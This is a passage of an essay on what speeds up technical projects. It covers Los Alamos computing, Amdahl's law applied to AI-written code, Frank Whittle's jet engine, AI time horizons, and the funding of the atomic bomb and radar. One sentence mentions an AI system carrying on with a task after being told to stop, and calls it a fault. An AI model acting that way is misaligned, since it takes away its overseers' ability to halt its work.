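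They managed it by correcting mistakes faster, which did shorten a single calculation. A mistake on one card affected only its neighbours at first, then spread a little further through the deck with each cycle. The operators took about ten cards around the mistake and ran them separately, instead of stopping to redo the work. Ten cards went round faster than the full deck of fifty, so the small deck caught up and they could put the corrected cards back.

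Feynman says they finished in time. They may not have brought the test forward, since the calculation predicted the performance of a design that the laboratory had already chosen. The earlier simulations probably influenced the date more. They helped to rule out the design that physicists had favoured until late 1944 and supported a more conservative one that Christy had proposed that September. Most of those simulations came before the reorganisation.

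The 1945 improvement therefore came mainly from management, with some inventiveness from the operators. Feynman's contribution was to see that they needed to know the purpose of their work, and he needed Oppenheimer's authority to tell them. A less capable group might have gained little from the lecture. Nelson recalled in *Early Computing at Los Alamos* (1982), written with Nicholas Metropolis, that none of the operators had used punched-card machines before. But the Army detachment that supplied many of them averaged 133 on the Army's classification test, the highest of any unit, according to Archer. Secrecy had kept the operators from using their ability. The hand-computing group never received the same explanation, and nobody knows whether it would have sped up too.

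### Doing less arithmetic

Hans Bethe, who led the Theoretical Division, used to race Feynman at mental arithmetic and usually won. To square 48, he noted that it is 2 less than 50, subtracted 2 from 25 to get 23 hundreds, and added the square of 2 to get 2,304. This works because (50 − *x*)² = 100(25 − *x*) + *x*². Feynman checked the answer on a desk calculator, which anyone could use with a little training. Fast mental arithmetic was useful in meetings, but machines were about to replace even John von Neumann's celebrated skill at it.

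Other people saved time by finding a way to avoid most of the arithmetic. Feynman once struggled to explain the results of an elaborate calculation, and began describing the problem to Enrico Fermi. Fermi stopped him before he got to the results, worked out roughly what they must be, and explained them simply. On a visit to Chicago before Los Alamos opened, Feynman suggested a different approach to a problem that a group had worked on for three months, and they solved it in half an hour. Feynman is the source for both stories, so the times may be exaggerated.

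Choosing an approximation means deciding which parts of a problem affect the answer enough to keep. This is closer to insight than to calculation, and at Los Alamos it was sometimes faster than using machines. In 1945 IBM set up a laboratory at Columbia University, partly to help with calculations of the radiation from the bombs. The laboratory completed two time steps a day. Archer reports that the effort eventually stopped because analytical methods, which manipulate the equations themselves, were quicker.

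Better mathematics also sped up the gun-type calculations. The laboratory had ordered punched-card machines for these, and Mitchell had hoped the machines would make them faster, but the laboratory used the machines for implosion instead. In the summer of 1944 the theorists finally put the gun-type problems into a form that the hand-computing group could handle quickly. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, Bethe also recalled a formula that he and Feynman had derived for the energy released by a bomb, extending an earlier one by Robert Serber. He said it had worked very well. A good formula can spare people a separate simulation for each case they want to consider.

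Lewis cites the historian Lillian Hoddeson and her co-authors, who argue that the theorists' skill in making useful approximations was a key reason the laboratory finished so quickly. The theorists had to simplify even when they used machines, because a fully realistic calculation would have taken too long. But simplifying too much could give a wrong answer, and using a machine would not prevent that. J. Carson Mark, a later head of the Theoretical Division, warned that people should estimate a result before computing it, since nobody can remove every flaw from a complex model. Lazarus and colleagues call this "Carson's Caution".

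### Ulam and Everett check the hydrogen bomb

Both skills were used on Teller's first scheme for a hydrogen bomb. According to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a history of the early programme, Teller and his colleagues had recognised two obvious technical obstacles by the time of the first Soviet fission test in 1949: computing and the supply of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen.

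The electronic computer ENIAC could do in 30 seconds what took a human computer 20 hours, which made it about 2,400 times as fast. Its first large program, in December 1945, was a study of whether Teller's scheme was feasible. The problem filled a million punched cards. The physicists still had to leave out important effects to make the calculation manageable, and the results did not settle the question.

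In early 1950 Ulam and another mathematician, Cornelius Everett, worked through a simplified version of the problem by hand, using slide rules and desk calculators and guessing at quantities they had no practical way to compute. Within months they found that the scheme would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and that it might not work at all. Larger, more detailed calculations on ENIAC later that year supported their findings, and were harder for Teller to dispute than Ulam and Everett's guesses.

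If the alternative was to wait for the ENIAC runs, Ulam and Everett's hand calculation brought the bad news about the old scheme forward by a few months. It is harder to say how much this sped up the hydrogen bomb, because a workable bomb still needed the Teller–Ulam idea of 1951, which neither calculation supplied. The hand work could have saved at most those few months, and only if losing faith in the old scheme led Ulam and Teller to look for another.

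Machines probably contributed more once there was a promising design to check. Los Alamos staff used computers elsewhere in the country, including one at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington in 1951. The laboratory then built its own, the MANIAC, which Lazarus and colleagues say cut the time for implosion calculations from several months to a few days.

### How much a faster calculation speeds up a project

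Making calculation a thousand times faster does not make a project a thousand times faster, because the other work takes as long as before. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that people spend calculating, and *s* the number of times faster that this share becomes. If the original project takes one unit of time, the new one takes (1 − *p*) for the other work plus *p*/*s* for the calculation. So

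overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If calculation takes a fifth of a project's time and becomes a thousand times faster, then *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 1000, and the overall speedup is 1 / (0.8 + 0.0002), or about 1.25. A project that would have taken 30 months, six of them spent calculating, now takes 24 months and a few hours, and even infinitely fast calculation would save only those few hours.

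The first increases in calculating speed bring most of the benefit. With *p* at 0.2, the 3.4-fold gain implied by the historians' counts would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.16, and Feynman's ninefold gain by 1.22. Going from nine times to a thousand times would add less than 3 per cent to the project's speed. Choosing between Feynman's figures and the historians' therefore hardly changes the estimate of how much sooner the bomb was ready, unless calculation took up much more than a fifth of the time. Nobody has measured the share for Los Alamos, and 0.2 is only an illustration.

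The formula assumes that calculation and other work never overlap. But physicists calculated while other people built factories and tested explosives, so *p* should include only the calculation on the critical path.

It also assumes that people do the same calculations as before, only faster, which they rarely do. Lazarus and colleagues estimate that computing speed at Los Alamos rose by a factor of between a hundred million and a billion from the early 1940s to the 1970s. For many years the laboratory still tried to double its capacity every two years, because its work kept requiring more. People who can calculate quickly compare more designs and include effects they once had to ignore, so the project may take just as long but produce something better.

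The formula underestimates the benefit when a simulation replaces a physical test, because the simulation then shortens the other work as well as the calculation. The wartime laboratory could not build a series of plutonium bombs to compare designs, so it used simulations in place of tests that would have been slow or impossible. A simulation must still be checked against reality, and for the plutonium bomb that required the test of July 1945.

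### Writing software in 2026

AI systems can now write code much faster than people, but a software project also involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and getting it to users. The formula should apply here too, with *p* as the share of time spent writing code.

Work that consists almost entirely of writing code should gain the most. A 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. The existing version already settles most questions about what the new one should do, and developers can compare the two. The problems that Mary Frankel gave her group were similar in that somebody else had already decided what to calculate.

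Even a port takes longer than writing its code. Suppose people would have needed a year to write the code and three months to test and correct it. Cutting the year to 11 days makes the writing about 33 times as fast. If testing and correction still take three months, the whole job is only about four and a half times as fast. The year and the three months are invented, but they show why lines written per day are a poor guide to when users will get a version they can rely on.

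Programmers usually review each other's proposed changes, or "pull requests", before adding them to the program. If AI helps each programmer produce three times as many changes but reviewers work no faster, the changes wait in a queue. Reviewers can also use AI, but code that nobody on the team wrote may take longer to understand.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If we treat these as speedups of 2.8 times in writing code and 1.3 times overall, the formula gives a *p* of about 0.36. Writing code would then have been a little over a third of the work of a release, and writing it instantly would increase releases by only about 56 per cent.

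This calculation is rough. The 180 per cent is the top of a range, so it may not describe the same programmers as the 30 per cent. Some of the extra activity may have gone into larger releases instead of more frequent ones. Some may also have gone into software that few people wanted, since downloads did not rise to match.

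## Persistence against official neglect: Frank Whittle and the jet engine

A good idea or a quick calculation saves no time if funders reject the project and its author drops it. Some inventors carry on after a refusal, and the standard British example is Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer who applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930 and saw a jet fighter enter service in 1944. Whittle gave up for several years, and officials helped him more than the popular version of his story suggests. In that version, they ignored him for years and he succeeded because he never gave up.

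### From the patent to the Meteor

In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then shoots out of the back, pushing the aircraft forward. The compressor, burner and turbine together make a gas turbine, and engineers had already thought of using one to turn a propeller. Whittle expected aircraft to fly much faster and higher, where piston engines lose power, and in 1929 he realised that a gas turbine could power them without a propeller.

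The Air Ministry rejected the idea because it thought the practical difficulties of any gas turbine were too great. Whittle applied for his patent on 16 January 1930 and tried to interest several firms that year. Most shared the ministry's doubts, and Whittle recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), a lecture to engineers, that an industrial depression was a bad time to propose an expensive idea. He later let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee.

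In May 1935, while Whittle was studying engineering at Cambridge, R. D. Williams, a friend from his days as a cadet, wrote to him. Williams and his partner, J. C. B. Tinling, ran a small company that sold cigarette machines. They offered to find money for the engine in return for a quarter share each, and made contact with an investment bank, O. T. Falk and Partners. In 1936 the bank put £2,000 into a new company, Power Jets, with an option to invest £18,000 more.

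The engine first ran on 12 April 1937. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a chronology on a website devoted to Whittle, Power Jets was short of money by July, and a £250 bank loan kept it going for only two weeks. The Air Ministry signed a contract for £5,000 in March 1938. The turbine failed in May, and in June the company had £1,200 left.

On 30 June 1939 David Pye, the ministry's Director of Scientific Research, watched the engine run at up to 16,000 revolutions per minute. The ministry then agreed to buy it, lend it back and order another for flight. A small experimental aircraft, the Gloster E.28/39, flew with a Whittle engine for 17 minutes on 15 May 1941. The RAF began using its first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, in July 1944. Churchill Archives Centre's *Whittle List* (2025), a catalogue of Whittle's papers, gives the same outline from 1939 onwards.

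### How much official neglect there was

The evidence of official neglect is strongest for the early 1930s. King (1951) wrote in *A Decade of Jets* that almost nobody in England worked on gas turbines for aircraft for about six years after the refusal. The ministry did not even keep the patent secret, so anyone could read it from April 1931.

But the RAF was generous to Whittle himself. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, a doctoral thesis on the British aircraft industry, notes that the RAF had stopped sending officers to Cambridge but made an exception for him. It then gave him an extra year there, which Whittle called "really a device to enable me to continue work on the engine". After that it put him on its Special Duty List, so that he could work for Power Jets on RAF pay. Officially he could give the company six hours a week, but he had no other duties and worked full time. The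 RAF also promoted him without the usual examination. The Air Ministry had a stake in the company from the start, because Whittle held some of his shares in trust for it.

The ministry was interested but less generous with cash. In July 1937 Pye suggested paying £1,000 for a report on the work, £2,000 for each of two sets of ten-hour runs at increasing speeds, and £5,000 for the engine itself. This schedule would have let officials spend more as the evidence improved. The ministry later cut the total offer from £10,000 to £5,000. Nahum thinks its contracts staff may have distrusted a company that depended on a bank, especially since the bank had raised only about £5,000 and had not taken up its option.

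By then the ministry also had more use for such an engine than in 1930. Before radar, fighters had to patrol for long periods and needed to save fuel. Once radar could warn of a raid, they could wait on the ground, and a fast climb mattered more than fuel consumption. Henry Tizard, the scientist the RAF trusted most on air defence, wrote to the bank in June 1937 in support of Whittle. He called the project a gamble, but a better one than many that had received a lot of money. He also hoped private investors would fund it, so that fewer people would hear of the work. Nahum describes Power Jets as almost a substitute for an official project.

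"Neglect" fairly describes the official treatment of gas turbine research between 1930 and 1935, but not the RAF's treatment of Whittle. For 1936 to 1939, "underfunded" is more accurate. After that the state paid for nearly everything, and Nahum argues that the ministry was too indulgent to Whittle for too long.

### How steadily Whittle persisted

In his lecture Whittle said that in the early 1930s he "gave up hope" of getting the idea to the practical stage, though he still did some work on paper at intervals. When Williams and Tinling approached him, he thought them extremely optimistic and saw "just a bare chance" that something might come of it. Williams and Tinling did more than Whittle to rescue the idea in 1935, and without Williams's letter it might well have gone undeveloped.

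Whittle's persistence from 1936 is much harder to dispute. At first the engine kept accelerating out of control. Fuel burned in the wrong places, the compressor gave too little pressure, and repeated modifications made hardly any difference. The engine had gone through two complete redesigns by October 1938. In September 1940 Power Jets had 70 staff and still only one complete engine. Whittle had a nervous breakdown in December 1941 and went back to work a month later.

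In 1938 Whittle considered returning to ordinary RAF duties. By his account, a senior official named William Farren told him that the ministry's interest rested entirely on its confidence in him and that it would not consider a successor. If Farren meant it, nobody would have replaced Whittle at Power Jets in those years, and any substitute would have had to come from elsewhere.

### Why Whittle thought the experts were wrong

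Alan Arnold Griffith, a leading scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation research centre, met Whittle in 1929 and probably wrote the ministry's reply. Griffith took gas turbines seriously and had proposed one of his own to drive a propeller. In 1926 he had argued that existing compressors wasted energy because air flowed badly over their blades, and that engineers should design the blades like small wings. The reply predicted that somebody would almost certainly build a successful gas turbine, but only after compressors and turbines had become much more efficient.

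A little arithmetic shows why efficiency was so important. Let *C* be the work that a perfect compressor would need and *T* the work that a perfect turbine would supply. Real machines waste some of it. If their efficiencies are *e*c and *e*t, then

work left over = *e*t × *T* − *C* / *e*c.

The temperature that turbine blades could withstand limited how far *T* could exceed *C*. Suppose *C* is 100 units, *T* is 200 and the turbine is 75 per cent efficient, so that it supplies 150. A compressor that is 80 per cent efficient needs 125, which leaves 25 for moving the aircraft. At 65 per cent it needs 154, and the engine can't keep itself turning. Only the two compressor efficiencies are real figures. Whittle designed his compressor for 80 per cent, and the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65.

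Whittle thought engineers had come to accept low efficiencies as inevitable, and he believed he could avoid many of the losses. He also saw that a jet aircraft would make the problem easier. The air is cold at high altitude, which raises *T* relative to *C*. The aircraft's speed rams air into the engine, which provides part of the compression with little loss. The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the gas's expansion produces the jet without incurring turbine losses. An engine that turned a propeller would benefit less from these effects and would also lose energy in its gears and propeller.

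Whittle correctly judged that a jet engine could work, but he overestimated how well its components would perform and underestimated how long it would take to make one work well. In the 1937 tests the compressor performed far below expectations, and the turbine almost certainly fell well short too. He later called his 80 per cent figure "very optimistic indeed". But the engine ran, and he concluded from the results that further improvement was possible.

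### Hans von Ohain and the help of a manufacturer

Hans von Ohain, a physicist at the University of Göttingen, began research on jet propulsion in about 1934. His professor was a friend of the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, who hired von Ohain in 1936. Heinkel's firm built a simple sheet-metal demonstration engine that burned hydrogen. Using hydrogen postponed the problem of burning liquid fuel, which Power Jets did not solve until October 1940. Von Ohain dated his engine's first run to March 1937, a month before Whittle's, but Heinkel dated it to September.

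An aircraft with one of von Ohain's engines flew on 27 August 1939, almost 21 months before the E.28/39. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) gives costs for the demonstration engines that are not very different, about $20,000 for von Ohain's and $30,000 for Whittle's. But Heinkel could start immediately on a flight engine and an aircraft, while Whittle waited more than two years after his engine's first run for an order, long enough to account for the whole gap between the two flights.

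Von Ohain brought forward the world's first jet flight, but he probably did little to hasten the first German jet squadron. Heinkel's aircraft made two flights of six minutes each, and none of von Ohain's engines went into mass production. The main German jet fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 262, used an engine from Junkers, where Herbert Wagner had started separate work on gas turbines in the mid-1930s.

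Whittle's supporters suspect that von Ohain's idea was not his own. In Cambridge University Engineering Department's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* (2010), Ian Whittle, a member of the family, reports that German trade officials in London bought copies of Frank Whittle's patent and sent them to research institutes and manufacturers. Mortimer, in the engineering press article *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, adds that von Ohain arrived at Göttingen in 1932, soon after details of the patent had reached the university, and thinks the patent must have been "the gossip of the day".

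This shows only that von Ohain could have known of the patent. Mortimer offers no testimony from him or his teachers, and Ian Whittle's own chronology describes von Ohain's design as a unique form of gas turbine. If the patent influenced von Ohain, Whittle deserves some credit for German jets as well; otherwise, von Ohain had the idea independently within about five years. Many British and German engineers could have read the patent from 1931 onwards, but nobody built an engine from it for several years, which suggests that finding a willing backer was harder than having the idea.

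### Who would have built a British jet without Whittle

The most likely British substitute for Whittle was the RAE, where Griffith's ideas led to an axial engine, in which air flows straight through rows of blades. Whittle used a centrifugal compressor, in which a spinning wheel flings the air outwards. Axial compressors were harder to get right, but they made engines slimmer and eventually became standard in the more powerful jets.

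The RAE had dropped gas turbines in 1930, and Power Jets seems to have revived the work. The Air Ministry asked the RAE to assess Whittle's design, and Griffith's report was negative. But in March 1937 the expert committee that considered his report concluded that the ministry should take up gas turbines urgently. The RAE got permission to proceed, and the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers was to build the engine. The sources that credit Power Jets with this revival all favour Whittle. Still, they describe a specific chain of events, and Nahum, who is much less sympathetic to him, also dates the new programme to 1937.

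The RAE and Metropolitan-Vickers were slower than Whittle. Until the RAE switched to jets in 1939, they were working on engines to turn a propeller. Tizard thought Metropolitan-Vickers was making progress, but without real drive.

If, without Power Jets, the RAE had still returned to gas turbines in 1937 and switched to jets in 1939, it would have had five years to get a jet into service by July 1944. Whittle had the same amount of time between the order for a flight engine and the first Meteors in service. If the RAE's slower pace had delayed it by up to a year, Whittle saved between zero and one year.

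If the RAE, without Power Jets, had waited for the outbreak of war in 1939 to start again, everything after that would have happened two years later, and Whittle would have saved two to three years. The saving is unlikely to be much larger, because Britain would have met German jets in 1944 and captured some in 1945. The Americans flew a jet a year after receiving a Whittle engine in October 1941. If Britain had likewise needed a year to fly a jet based on a German engine and another to get it into service, it would have had a squadron by 1947.

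The estimated saving therefore ranges from zero to three years. The evidence that Power Jets revived the RAE's work favours the upper half of that range, in which case the first British jet squadron would have formed after the war without Whittle. The saving for jet aviation in general was probably smaller. Nahum traces the main post-war Rolls-Royce engines back to Griffith's axial work, and suggests that Whittle's centrifugal engine could be seen as a stopgap.

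It is unclear how much the original refusal delayed the jet engine. Mortimer believes full government backing for Whittle might have shortened the war. Nahum thinks the jet was premature even in 1939, when metals, machining and instruments were barely good enough. New alloys that let turbine blades last more than 25 hours did not reach Britain until mid-1942. A well-funded programme in 1930 would have had to wait for many of these advances, although it might have asked metallurgists for better alloys sooner. It could also have accepted engines that wore out quickly, as Germany later did.

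### Outsiders, officials and established firms

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit, partly because they focus on different stages of the work. The historian Edward Constant explained in a 1980 book why outsiders saw the need for a jet first (summarised in Budrass, 2018, *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*). Piston engines still worked well in 1930, but aerodynamic theory already predicted that propellers would become inefficient at very high speeds. The few men who took this seriously, including Whittle and von Ohain, knew aerodynamics and worked outside the established engine industry.

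Nahum objects that Constant relied too much on Whittle's own account. If we assume that officials were trapped in an old way of thinking, we may overlook their good reasons for doubt. He also found that officials and engineers, such as Griffith, were more open to gas turbines than Constant allows.

*Making Jet Engines in World War II* (Giffard, 2016) shifts attention from inventors to manufacturers and government decisions about production. Giffard argues that established firms, above all Rolls-Royce, turned the jet into a usable machine. In a review of the book, Russell finds this convincing because Power Jets lacked the manufacturing skill to lead mass production. In her earlier thesis, Giffard went further and concluded that Whittle's and von Ohain's work had no lasting consequences, while the RAE's did.

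Mortimer attacks that thesis for starting in 1936 instead of 1928, when Whittle had his first ideas, and for what he calls gross errors of fact. His best point is that if Power Jets revived the RAE's work, the lasting consequences of that work are partly due to Whittle.

Budrass accepts much of what Giffard wrote about Britain but thinks it supports Constant. Giffard gives many examples of established firms and officials who did not grasp how important the jet was and gave it low priority. Budrass objects mainly to her account of Germany, which describes German jets as cheap replacements for piston engines, made in desperation. German firms built almost 6,500 jet engines during the war and British firms about 745. The main German engine needed an overhaul after 25 hours, compared with 150 for the British Welland. Budrass replies that 25 hours was enough, because one type of German fighter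 on the Western front in 1942 lasted only that long on average.

He also argues that Germany took jets seriously early on. In February 1939 its air ministry planned to spend the equivalent of £2.27 million on jets and rockets in 1940 and 1941, while Power Jets received £1.3 million between 1939 and 1943. The comparison is skewed in Germany's favour, because the German figure is planned spending that includes rockets, while the British figure is what one company actually received.

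These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Outsiders were decisive in the early years, when nobody else was working on a jet engine, and established firms were decisive after 1940, when the problem was to build reliable engines in quantity. Official support mattered throughout. Whittle may have been very hard to replace in 1937 but quite easy to replace by 1943.

The popular story owes much to Whittle and people close to him. He wrote a bitter memoir, helped a biographer, and played himself in The National Archives' film *The Wonder Jet*, which shows him struggling against all obstacles. The family chronology and the Whittle website are useful for dates and sums, but less reliable on officials' motives.

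### Most rejected ideas deserve it

People remember Whittle because his idea worked. An inventor who spends ten years on an engine that could never run may be just as persistent, but few historians will write about him. So we can't learn how often persistence succeeds by studying famous people who persisted.

Being right is not always enough to speed up a project either, as the engineer Vladimir Pavlecka found. He began working on a gas turbine in the United States in 1933. His employer, the Douglas Aircraft Company, sent the proposal to experts, who agreed that the engine would not work and would be useless even if it did. In 1939 he moved to Northrop on condition that the company seriously consider a jet. The Army and Navy turned him down too. In 1941 they ordered a much more difficult engine that drove a propeller, but it was obsolete before it could fly. According to Air & Space Forces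 Magazine, which relied partly on Pavlecka's own recollections, he knew throughout that he was right. His work saved little or no time, because American jets came from Whittle's design.

*Timing Technology*, an essay about start-up companies, collects many similar cases. People tried to sell videophones and virtual reality decades before the equipment was good enough, and others later succeeded with much the same idea. In such cases, persistence helps only if the inventor can keep going until everything else the idea needs is ready.

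Suppose, for illustration, that officials reject 1,000 proposals, of which 20 would have succeeded. The officials would be right 98 per cent of the time, so one famous mistake is weak evidence of how good their judgement was. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the inventors with good ideas are confident enough to persist, as are 30 per cent of those with bad ideas. Then 18 inventors with good ideas and 294 with bad ones carry on, so only about 6 per cent of the persistent inventors are right. A success would have to be worth more than 17 times the cost of an average attempt to make up for the failures.

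Greater stamina would not change that percentage, because all 312 would continue for longer, including the 294 who should stop. Better judgement would raise it a lot. If only 3 per cent of the inventors with bad ideas persisted, there would be about 29 of them alongside the same 18 with good ideas, and 38 per cent of the persistent inventors would be right. A success would then need to be worth only about 2.6 times the cost of an attempt.

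Early tests can also improve the odds, because they give people with bad ideas a reason to stop. Power Jets needed only a few thousand pounds to find out whether its engine would run. If the first test had required a whole aircraft, Whittle would probably never have reached it.

### What stamina can't supply

Whittle's intelligence contributed most clearly to his persistence through his judgement of what compressors could achieve. His persistence also depended heavily on his position in the RAF, which paid his salary, educated him and let him work on the engine, but could have posted him abroad at any time. He also needed a workshop and sponsors. Equally able inventors without these advantages would probably have had to stop.

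Whittle also had to know when to change his methods. He kept the basic idea of a jet but rebuilt the engine repeatedly, and the burners that solved the combustion problem came from Shell. Persisting with the original burners would have taken just as much determination but would not have produced a working engine.

AI systems don't get tired or run out of savings, though someone has to pay for their computing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "50 per cent time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the AI succeeds about half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

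METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. The rise from minutes to many hours is far too large for that correction to explain. But the figures describe how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI kept working, and the AI fails half the time on tasks of that length.

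Even 16 hours is very short compared with the four years between the first run of Whittle's engine and its first flight. If an AI system were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task and could never recover, a horizon of 16 hours would give it about a one in a thousand chance of completing a 160-hour task, roughly a month's work. That estimate is too pessimistic for a system that notices and corrects its mistakes. Whittle's engine failed repeatedly, and the project survived because he could work out what had gone wrong.

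METR's tasks also have a known standard of success, whereas Whittle had to decide whether to continue after disappointing results. A longer time horizon doesn't show that an AI system can make that decision well. Epoch AI's 172 failed attempts on unsolved mathematics problems show that persistence alone doesn't solve a problem that is beyond the system. Most people responsible for an AI system would also consider it a fault if the system carried on after they told it to stop. In practice, a person would have to decide that a rejected idea deserved more work.

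If AI can keep working on a problem at low cost, many more unlikely ideas could still be worth pursuing. In the invented example, a success has to be worth more than 17 times the cost of an attempt, so if AI made attempts a hundred times cheaper, much smaller successes would justify the failures. This applies best to ideas that a computer can test by itself, such as a proof or a program, and less to a new engine, which still needs metal parts and somewhere safe to run.

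## Political advocacy: winning money and priority

Whittle could test his engine with a few thousand pounds of private money, but an atomic bomb cost so much that somebody had to persuade a government to pay for it. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three.

The factories had to wait for the larger sum, so anyone who got the government to commit it a year sooner might have brought the bomb forward by nearly as much. An advocate who succeeds where others failed may have a better argument, a stronger reputation or better access to the people who decide. The American decision took more than two years and involved several advocates, so we can check which of these three changed at each step.

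### How the United States decided to build the bomb

In 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Eugene Wigner, tried to interest Americans in uranium but failed. The government had no tradition of paying for such research, as the historian Goldberg (1995) explains in *Big Science*, and the private foundations that already supported nuclear physics would not pay for this work. Szilard then thought of using Albert Einstein's fame. In August Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt what fission might make possible and warning him that Germany had stopped exporting uranium ore. Alexander Sachs, who knew Roosevelt, agreed to deliver it but could not get an appointment until October.

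Szilard's argument had hardly changed since the earlier refusals, but he now had Einstein's signature and Sachs's access to Roosevelt. The episode therefore comes close to testing the effect of an advocate's position separately from the argument. Roosevelt heard the case and set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, but authorised only $6,000.

Goldberg reports that by mid-1940, with some further money, physicists had established that uranium-235 was the isotope responsible for fission and that each fission released two or three neutrons. In April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had already published a measurement of the neutrons released. Einstein's letter therefore probably saved little time directly. It did lead the government to set up a uranium programme that it could later expand, although the programme's chairman was in no hurry to do so.

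The argument became much stronger in July 1941. The British MAUD committee, set up in response to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years. Briggs filed his copy of the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in late August, discovered this, and described the British results to Ernest Lawrence, who joined him in pressing for action.

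However, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research, including Briggs's committee, also had the report. He received a draft in July, according to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, brought Enrico Fermi and the chemist Harold Urey into the uranium work and asked the physicist Arthur Compton to lead a new review, partly to check the British figures. Ord attributes a five-month delay to Briggs but may be counting from earlier British papers, because Oliphant arrived less than two months after the July draft.

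The Department of Energy attributes the MAUD report's influence partly to the committee's credibility with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. Oliphant took the report's argument, unchanged, to Lawrence, who had won a Nobel Prize, ran one of the largest physics laboratories in the country, and could get the attention of Conant and Compton. In September, according to the Nuclear Museum, Conant was insisting that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

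On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace without waiting for Compton's review. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* reports that Bush summarised the British findings, discussed cost and duration, and stressed how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without further permission.

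Compton reported on 6 November that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. The project did not get top priority until that September, the month Groves took over.

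Pearl Harbor makes it hard to say how much time the advocates of 1941 saved. If Bush had not gone to Roosevelt in October, Compton's findings and America's entry into the war would have given someone else strong reason to go by the end of the year. The meeting may have saved two or three months, or somewhat more if that person had been less effective. Oliphant's share depends on whether Bush would have acted on the draft anyway. If Bush needed Lawrence's pressure, then Oliphant, Lawrence and Bush share the credit for the same few months.

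### Two views of Vannevar Bush

Ord lists Bush among the people who most affected the bomb programme because he and Briggs were "very influential in blocking acceleration" of it. Others describe him as its decisive advocate. Blank (2023), in the blog post *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*, writes that Bush and Conant ran the programme from mid-1940 to mid-1942 and laid the groundwork for the Manhattan Project.

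Ord's view fits the first of those years best. Bush had authority over the uranium committee but left Briggs in charge, and relied on reviews by the National Academy of Sciences instead of committing serious money. Briggs was still chairman after a reorganisation at the end of 1941, as Smyth records in the official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945). By the time of that reorganisation, though, Conant sat on the committee as Bush's representative, and a small group around Bush and Wallace made the broad policy decisions.

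The case for Bush as an advocate rests on his actions from July 1941. According to the Department of Energy's account, adapted from a history by F. G. Gosling, he started work before Roosevelt replied. He put a chemical engineer, Eger Murphree, in charge of engineering studies and pilot plants, and made Urey, Lawrence and Compton heads of research. On 18 December the committee gave Lawrence $400,000, nearly 70 times the sum Einstein had won with his letter. In *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* (March 1942), Bush assured the president that he had "expedited this work in every way possible", although officials can be expected to tell the person who gave an order that they are carrying it out quickly.

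Both views can be right, because they describe different periods. Bush held the programme back until the British made a convincing case, then pushed it hard. His caution in 1940 was understandable, since no American had yet shown that a bomb was practical and the country needed its physicists for radar. But a more curious administrator might have paid somebody to look for the best design, and the Americans might then have considered fast neutrons a year earlier. Bush may therefore have delayed the bomb overall, even though he was its most effective advocate in autumn 1941.

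His change of mind is also evidence about what persuades officials. Bush was just as intelligent in 1940 as in 1941 and already had access to the president, but he lacked an argument that he believed.

### Divided roles: radar and Bletchley Park

British radar got its first money much faster, and no single person had to be good at everything. In January 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio "death ray" could disable aircraft. He disguised the question as a sum about heating eight pints of water from several kilometres away and gave it to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. Wilkins found that this would take far more power than was achievable. But he knew that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their reception, and he calculated that an aircraft would reflect enough of a radio signal to reveal its position.

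Watson-Watt wrote this up and promoted it to a new committee on air defence under Henry Tizard. Hugh Dowding, the senior RAF officer who controlled the research money, wanted a demonstration first. On 26 February Watson-Watt and Wilkins used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber up to about eight miles away, and Dowding soon released about £10,000.

Wilkins had neither the status nor the office to obtain that money, but his superior, Watson-Watt, had both. The Air Ministry had already set up Tizard's committee to look for ideas of this kind, so Watson-Watt did not have to find an audience for his proposal. Because of the test at Daventry, Dowding also did not have to take anybody's word for the physics. Advocates of the atomic bomb had no such demonstration to offer in 1941. The first reactor did not run until December 1942, and even that was far from a bomb.

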